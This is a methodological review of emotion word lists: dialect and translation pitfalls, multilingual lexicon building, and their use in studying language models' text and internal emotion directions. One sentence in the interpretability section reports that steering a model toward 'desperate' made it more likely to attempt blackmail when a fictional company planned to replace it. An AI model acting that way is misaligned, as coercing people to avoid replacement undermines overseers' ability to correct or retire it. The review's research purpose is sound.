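A list made for one variety of English can miss emotion in another. For example, a list without *chuffed* and *gutted* will miss some British expressions of delight and disappointment. Using a list on another variety can also lead to counting emotion that isn't there. In African American English, for example, *bad* can be a compliment, and in many communities friends swear at one another affectionately.

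A few unevenly used words can make a lexicon's results misleading. In the study of US counties, *lol*, *love* and *good* were enough to turn the correlation between LIWC scores and happiness negative.

Acerbi and colleagues compared American and British books and found that emotion words had become relatively more common in American books since about 1960. They took this as support for the popular idea that American authors express more emotion. But they found a very similar divergence in 307 words with almost no content, such as *and*, *the* and *you*, and no such divergence in random words or the names of large cities. This suggests that the two collections had diverged in style more generally. American prose may have become more conversational, or the American collection may have gained more conversational books, and counts of emotion words alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

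To measure dialect error directly, researchers need hand-labelled samples from both groups and readers who know the dialect well enough not to mistake friendly swearing for anger.

### What translation loses

Most languages have no large emotion lexicon, so researchers often translate an English one. The web page *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2011) offers EmoLex in 108 languages besides English, translated with Google Translate in August 2022. Mohammad and Turney justify this by saying that most words keep their emotional associations across languages. They warn that some translations may be wrong and others may be the English word in another alphabet.

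A correct translation can still be a poor emotion word. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) draws on a 2019 study by Joshua Jackson and colleagues, who compared the emotion vocabulary of 2,474 languages. They looked for colexification, where one word covers several concepts, as Spanish *pueblo* means both "people" and "village". They linked 24 emotion concepts in pairs, according to how many languages use the same word for both.

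Language families differ in which emotions they group under one word. In Persian, for example, one word (*ænduh*) covers grief and regret, whereas in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, one word (*dard*) covers grief and anxiety. A translated list that gives both words the sadness label of *grief* will count some Dargwa expressions of anxiety as sadness.

Near-equivalent words cause similar problems in widely spoken languages. Ries and colleagues cite research showing that English *frustration* is close to anger, while its French and Spanish counterparts are closer to sadness. A common Chinese word for *proud* can also mean arrogant, so the label "joy" fits it less well than the English word.

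Jackson and colleagues also found that all the language families separate emotions mainly by valence and arousal. Translation should therefore preserve a word's pleasantness better than its association with anger or sadness. This may help explain why translated lists followed valence well in Teodorescu and Mohammad's arc tests, while the German EmoLex found only 6% of angry sentences.

Another option is to translate the texts into English and use an English list. Saad and colleagues cite one study in which this competed well with methods made for each language. In another study they cite, translating English resources into Spanish hurt performance so much that its authors recommended building Spanish ones from scratch.

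### Building lexicons for 91 languages

Buechel and colleagues used translation only as a starting point. They took Warriner and colleagues' English ratings, to which they had added scores for joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, and proceeded as follows:

1. Google's translation service gave each English word one translation, which received the English word's scores. German *Sonnenschein* thus got the scores of *sunshine*.
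2. A small neural network learned to predict these scores from word vectors in the target language.
3. The network then scored every word that had a vector, including words such as *Erdbeben* (earthquake) whose English equivalents were not on the original list. It also replaced the scores copied in the first step.

The lexicons have between about 100,000 and more than 2 million entries, some of which are typing errors. The translations cost €160 in all.

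Replacing the copied scores may seem odd, but it improved them. A mistranslated word gets a misleading score, while its vector still reflects how people use it. The table gives average correlations with human ratings for the translated words:

| Scores | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Fear | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from English | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
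| Predicted by the network | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The gain was largest for arousal, which suggests that translation preserves a word's valence better than its arousal. For words the network had not seen in training, the average correlations were about the same, at 0.85 for valence and 0.65 for arousal. These tests used 26 sets of human ratings in 12 languages.

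Buechel and colleagues had no suitable human ratings for the other languages, so they held back some translated words and compared the network's predictions with the scores copied from English. The correlation for valence was above 0.7 in 56 of the 91 languages. To test this substitute, they checked whether the languages where predictions matched the copied scores well were also those where predictions matched human ratings well. The two results correlated at 0.64 on average, but the correlations ranged from 0.27 for disgust to 0.91 for joy, and each was based on only 5 to 12 languages.

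The substitute test also uses the English score as the right answer. If speakers of another language find a word less pleasant than English speakers do, a lexicon that records this difference will score worse. The test can detect bad translations and poor vectors, but not the cultural differences that make translation risky.

### Unequal lists and unequal scales

Ries and colleagues compared current lexicons in four languages. For each language, they took the 200 most common words for feelings from personal stories posted online and checked how many were in the lexicon. They also converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1.

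| Language | Entries | Feeling words covered | Mean valence | Standard deviation of valence | Mean arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44,728 | 98.5% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 14,031 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| French | 2,001,517 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Chinese | 5,512 | 89% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The English list lacks 3 of the 200 words and the Spanish one lacks 40. Part of that gap may arise because Spanish adjectives have masculine and feminine forms and a list may contain only one. Reducing words to their dictionary forms would recover those matches. Without that step, a study of bilingual writers could find less emotion in their Spanish only because the program recognises fewer words.

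French has perfect coverage because its list is the one Buechel and colleagues generated by machine, but its scores are bunched together. A French word one standard deviation more pleasant than average scores 0.55, while an English word in the same position scores 0.75. A novel's French translation would therefore look emotionally flat beside the English original, and much calmer, with a mean arousal of 0.16 against about 0.6 in the other languages. A few extreme entries among the list's two million may have stretched the range and squeezed the rest together.

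Researchers can put the lists on a common scale by converting each language's scores to standard scores. This makes the rises and falls within each language easier to compare, but it also removes any real difference between the languages' averages.

Parallel texts provide a more direct check, because a sentence and its translation should express nearly the same emotion. Saad and colleagues translated WordNet-Affect's 1,551 English words into 3,207 Arabic ones by hand. They applied both lists to about 3,400 pairs of translated news sentences and found good to near-perfect agreement between the labels. Agreement was lower for articles on the same events from Euronews's English and Arabic services, and lowest between the BBC and Al Jazeera. Because the labels agreed on the translated sentences, the gap between the BBC and Al Jazeera probably reflects the reporting more than the lists. However,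 agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because both lists can miss the anger in the same sentences.

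## Emotion word lists in research on language models

Language model researchers use emotion word lists to measure the text that models write, to choose which concepts to look for inside a model, to keep emotion words out of test questions, and to score a model's answers. In the last three uses, the list shapes the experiment, so words missing from it can affect the results even when nobody counts words in a text.

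### Keywords in agents' posts

In January 2026, a social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf. Many agents there are publicly linked to their owner's Twitter account. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these links in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* to test whether agents resemble their owners. They compared posts by 10,659 agents from the network's first week with up to ten recent tweets by each owner, using 43 features such as topics, pronouns and emotion words.

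For the emotions they used five short keyword lists:

| Emotion | Keywords | Owners, per 1,000 words | Agents, per 1,000 words | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 14 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Joy | 13 | 0.99 | 3.32 | 0.001 |
| Fear | 13 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Sadness | 13 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Surprise | 11 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.022 |

According to the paper, a keyword matches any word that begins with it. The fear stem *terrif* would match *terrific*, and the anger word *resent* would match when an agent reports that it "resent" a file. *Happy* does not match *happiness*, and *anxious* does not match *anxiety*. The program may have matched words more strictly than the paper describes, because under this rule *mad* would also match *made*. *Made* normally accounts for about one English word in a thousand, which is twice the agents' entire anger rate.

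The correlations for anger, surprise and sadness are statistically significant, but they are tiny and depend on the very few pairs in which both the owner and the agent used a keyword for the emotion. An average owner's tweets come to roughly 130 words, so only about one owner in 45 would have used a sadness keyword. The agents wrote more but used these words less often, so a similar share of them would have used one. Chance alone would then produce about five such pairs for sadness, and a correlation of 0.020 corresponds to only four or five more. When Luo and colleagues removed 2,142 agents whose irregular posting times suggested that a person was involved, all three correlations lost significance, partly because the sample was smaller.

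The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on these lists. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of the 43 features, and for the share of negative language, measured by VADER, the correlation was 0.153. Luo and colleagues infer that agents pick up an owner's general tone more than particular emotions. That may be true, but VADER's list has thousands of words and the emotion lists have about a dozen each. A shorter list gives a noisier rate, which lowers the correlation even if the resemblance is just as strong.

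### Set phrases in assistant text

The agents used joy keywords more than three times as often as their owners did. Luo and colleagues connect this with the positive tone that researchers often find in model output. Stock phrases may explain part of the difference, since *excited*, *happy*, *glad* and *thrilled* are all on the joy list, and an agent new to a network is likely to write that it is excited to be there.

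Assistants also tend to open with "I'd be happy to help" and to decline with "I'm sorry, but I can't". "Happy" and "sorry" are both listed words used in their ordinary senses, so identifying word senses won't exclude them from the count. These phrases occur about once per reply whatever the subject, which complicates comparisons.

The share of emotion words in a model's replies depends partly on how long the replies are. A single *happy* makes up 2% of a 50-word reply and 0.25% of a 400-word one, so a model that uses the word once per reply will get a lower joy score if it writes longer answers. Counts can also change with the assistant's policy. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies of 100 words each and says *sorry* once in each refusal and nowhere else. If refusals rise from 2% to 6% of replies, *sorry* rises from 20 occurrences to 60, and the sadness score from a list that includes it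 triples if no other words on the list appear.

The phrase "I'd be happy to help" is relevant to a study of how assistants come across, because a user may well find it friendly, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model responds to a particular subject. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) needed emotionally neutral conversations for *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study at the AI company Anthropic. Their instructions for writing these conversations ruled out both "I'd be happy to help" and "Great question!"

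An analyst who can't control how the text is written can count the set phrases separately and report the result with and without them. Giving every model the same prompts also helps, because otherwise one model may have received more requests that it had to refuse.

### How emotional is model text?

The ABCDE collection, which Wahle and colleagues labelled with word lists, includes 68.9 million language-model texts from 15 datasets. For each emotion, it gives the average score, the number of matches and a yes-or-no flag. Comparing sources by the flag is risky when their texts differ in length.

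Wahle and colleagues report that joy words make up about 1.4% of the words in tweets, while emotion words make up about 0.01% of model text. The texts differ in genre as well as authorship, since tweets are often personal and the model texts include persuasive essays, chatbot replies and step-by-step reasoning.

Even so, 0.01% is hard to believe. At that rate, an assistant writing 200-word replies would use an emotion word in about one reply in fifty. Luo and colleagues' thirteen joy keywords alone made up 0.33% of the agents' words, about thirty times as much. The ABCDE model texts also include a large set of simple children's stories, which almost certainly contain words like *happy* and *sad*. A mistake in processing or units, such as printing a proportion of 0.01 (1%) as 0.01%, seems more likely than such a large difference in style. Until someone checks, the figure is poor evidence that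 models rarely use emotion words.

A study of therapy sessions compared more closely matched texts. Developers train counselling programs on conversations written by language models because real sessions are private. For *Feel the Difference?* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues transcribed 76 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy from public video sites and used the 58 that dealt with the three most common problems, such as anxiety. They compared these with ten samples of generated sessions on the same problems. For each session, they averaged the valence, arousal and dominance scores from the NRC VAD Lexicon over ten words at a time, moving forward one word at each step.

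Arousal varied much more in the real sessions, with an effect size of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Valence and dominance varied about equally in both kinds of session. The generated counsellors used more pleasant words than the real ones, which might be partly due to stock phrases of reassurance.

Ten words is a very short window for a lexicon. If generated speech had five scored words per window and real speech, with its hesitations and fillers, had four, random variation would be about 12% larger in the real sessions (√(5/4) ≈ 1.12). But this should affect all three scales, so it can't easily explain a large difference in arousal alone.

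Wang and colleagues also conclude that real speakers use more emotion words. Their evidence is mainly a measure of how long speakers stay outside their usual emotional range, not a count of emotion words. They found little similarity between the emotion arcs of real and generated sessions, but two real sessions also had little in common, so this isn't evidence that the generated ones are unrealistic. Sessions that people agree to publish may also differ from private ones.

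### From 171 words to directions inside a model

In the Anthropic study the words were a starting point for experiments on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words:

1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 in all. Each story followed a character who was feeling the emotion, but the instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
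2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation found in the neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

Each word gets a direction, a list of numbers that shows how activations in stories about that emotion differ from the rest. The researchers can then measure how strongly the activations for any new text point in that direction.

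Many of the 171 words would do badly on the tests for emotion words that Ortony, Clore and Foss proposed:

| What the word mainly describes | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| A trait | *docile*, *greedy*, *kind*, *lazy*, *obstinate*, *patient*, *stubborn*, *valiant* |
| A bodily state | *sleepy*, *sluggish*, *tired*, *worn out* |
| A state of thinking | *mystified*, *perplexed*, *puzzled*, *skeptical* |
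| A situation | *dependent*, *safe*, *stuck*, *trapped* |

The instructions asked for a character who "is feeling" each word, so a trait such as *greedy* became a passing state. The direction for *greedy* therefore probably reflects someone tempted by money in one scene more than a greedy person. This matters little for the main experiments, which use clear emotion words such as *desperate*, *calm* and *angry*. Sofroniew and colleagues also say the method would work for other concepts, such as hunger. Mixing traits with emotions matters more if someone cites the study as evidence that the model represents 171 emotions. The list also omits some common emotion words, including *disappointed* and *curious*.

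### Emotion or vocabulary?

The obvious objection to deriving the directions from stories is that a story can avoid an emotion's name and still be full of words that go with it. The model had instructions to make the emotion clear through actions, bodily sensations and tone of voice, so the characters tend to show their emotions openly. In the published samples, two nervous characters and a desperate one all wipe their palms on their jeans. The directions might therefore represent words about sweating and pacing. The *desperate* direction also makes the model more likely to produce the words *desperate*, *urgent* and *bankrupt*.

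*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this objection with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. The original stories were unavailable, so the test used other stories and the same procedure. Averaging these vectors was enough to identify a story's emotion, even when the topic was new and the emotion word was banned from the story. Vectors for the emotion words alone achieved most of this accuracy, although directions built from the stories scored 6 to 28 percentage points higher. Identifying the emotion in such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond associations between words.

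Sofroniew and colleagues' other tests address more of the objection. They wrote twelve requests that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps. Just before the model's reply, the activations generally pointed most strongly in the direction for the expected emotion. The wording of the requests still contains many clues, though. The one meant to suggest guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one meant to suggest fear mentions a break-in.

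A stronger test changed only one number in a user's message. The user writes that he feels great, has taken some Tylenol (a painkiller) and is free of pain, and asks for more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, the *terrified* direction became more active in the model's later layers. A word list would score both messages as equally cheerful. Average word vectors are also unlikely to produce this result, because they would differ only by the vector for one number. In another test, the later layers also distinguished feeling an emotion from *not* feeling it, which a plain word count can't do.

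These results make an explanation based on words alone unlikely for the examples tested, but the prompts were few and the researchers wrote them. Passages paired with neutral versions, such as Keeman's scenes, would allow a broader test. The experiments that changed the model's behaviour provide separate evidence against that explanation. Adding the *desperate* direction to the activations made an early version of the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a scenario where a fictional company planned to replace it, while adding *calm* made blackmail less likely. Static word vectors can't account for these changes, because the objection they support is about recognising emotions in text.

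Emotion that a character doesn't express at all is harder to study. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on conversations that included characters who hid their emotion or talked about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 for 76% of the hidden cases and 39% of the conversations on neutral topics, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training conversations, so the result doesn't show that the model tracks unexpressed emotion.

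### Keeping emotion words out of a test

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) uses a word list to filter the sentences in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If a sentence contains a word like *furious*, a model can get the right answer from that word without understanding the situation. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 sentences describes an event that gives one person a positive emotion and another a negative one. A language model wrote the sentences from situations described on Reddit, and a program sent back any that contained one of about seventy banned words and phrases.

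The ban covers names such as *happy* and *angry* as well as facial expressions and stock phrases such as "slumped shoulders". It is stricter about body language than the instructions for Claude's stories, which encouraged it. But a filter with seventy entries can't catch every English emotion name by itself. It also allows behaviour that reveals the emotion. In two of the paper's three example sentences, the angry person "argues" or "confronts" someone, so a program that linked those two verbs with anger would label both sentences correctly.

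The best of seven language models had an average F1 of 0.67 across the ten emotions. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of the positive labels and 89% of the negative ones, so the sentences are mostly clear to people. Some of the difficulty still comes from telling similar labels apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 96% of the cases of relief but only 20% of the cases of joy, and it labeled most of the positive emotions it missed as relief. When a sentence reports good news and names no feeling, joy, relief and gratitude can all be reasonable answers.

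Four ready-made emotion classifiers scored close to chance. Their developers had built them to find one emotion per text, but here they had to assign opposite emotions to two people, so the low scores don't show that they depend on emotion words. Retesting them with an emotion word put back into some of the sentences would show how much of the difficulty comes from banning those words. Bommana and colleagues had people label the finished sentences, which is a better check than the word filter because a text can pass any word list and still give the answer away or suggest no emotion.

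### Scoring a model's answers

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, hid those words, and asked 14 language models to fill them in. The hidden words included 251 different emotion terms. An exact comparison would mark a model wrong for guessing *scared* when the writer had used *afraid*, so the researchers compared the emotions associated with the two words, breaking each down into Plutchik's eight emotions plus positive and negative, the ten labels used in EmoLex.

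This gives credit for near misses, but the score depends on how the labels are compared. Suppose the list gives *afraid* the labels fear and negative, and *furious* the labels anger, disgust and negative. The two words agree on seven of the ten labels, mostly because both lack labels such as joy and trust. *Furniture*, which has no labels, agrees with *afraid* on eight, so a simple share of matching labels would rank it as the better guess. If only the labels that at least one of the two words has are counted, *furious* scores one in four and *furniture* scores zero.

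A word missing from the list causes the same problem. If the program treats it as a word without labels, an excellent answer scores no better than an unrelated word such as *furniture*. If the program drops it, the test covers only words in the lexicon. EmoLex's other weaknesses also affect the score, such as its lack of strength ratings and unreliable labels for anticipation.

A model can also do well on some posts by finding a word related to the hidden one elsewhere in the text. In one example that Shu and colleagues print, the answer is *afraid* and the writer later mentions being "scared". In another, the answer is *depressed* and the writer mentions "my depression".

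Other researchers accept only answers from a fixed set. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, asked seven small models to name the emotion in 36,308 comments from GoEmotions, which has 28 labels including neutral. A program searched each answer for one of these labels, allowing a few synonyms, and counted anything else as an error. When the models were not given the labels, 19% to 49% of their answers matched none of them. For a comment that praised someone's "flair" and carried the label *love*, one model answered "Positive Emotional State". The program counted this vague but correct answer as an error, just as it would have counted *grief*.

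Searching for a label anywhere in an answer can also mark wrong answers as correct. GoEmotions includes both *approval* and *disapproval*, and a search that ignores word boundaries finds *approval* inside *disapproval*, just as a bad stem matches unintended words.

Showing the models the list of labels raised accuracy in six of the seven to between 21% and 27%. Without the list, all seven had scored between 8% and 16%. The list hardly changed how the models' activations grouped the comments, and Iyer and colleagues conclude that it mainly helped the models produce a permitted name. Some of the original errors were therefore errors of vocabulary, though the scores were still low enough to show that the models also had difficulty with the task itself. These models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading ones, which should keep to a list more easily. Researchers can separate the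 two kinds of error by reporting the share of answers that match no label, as Iyer and colleagues did, and having people judge a sample of those answers.
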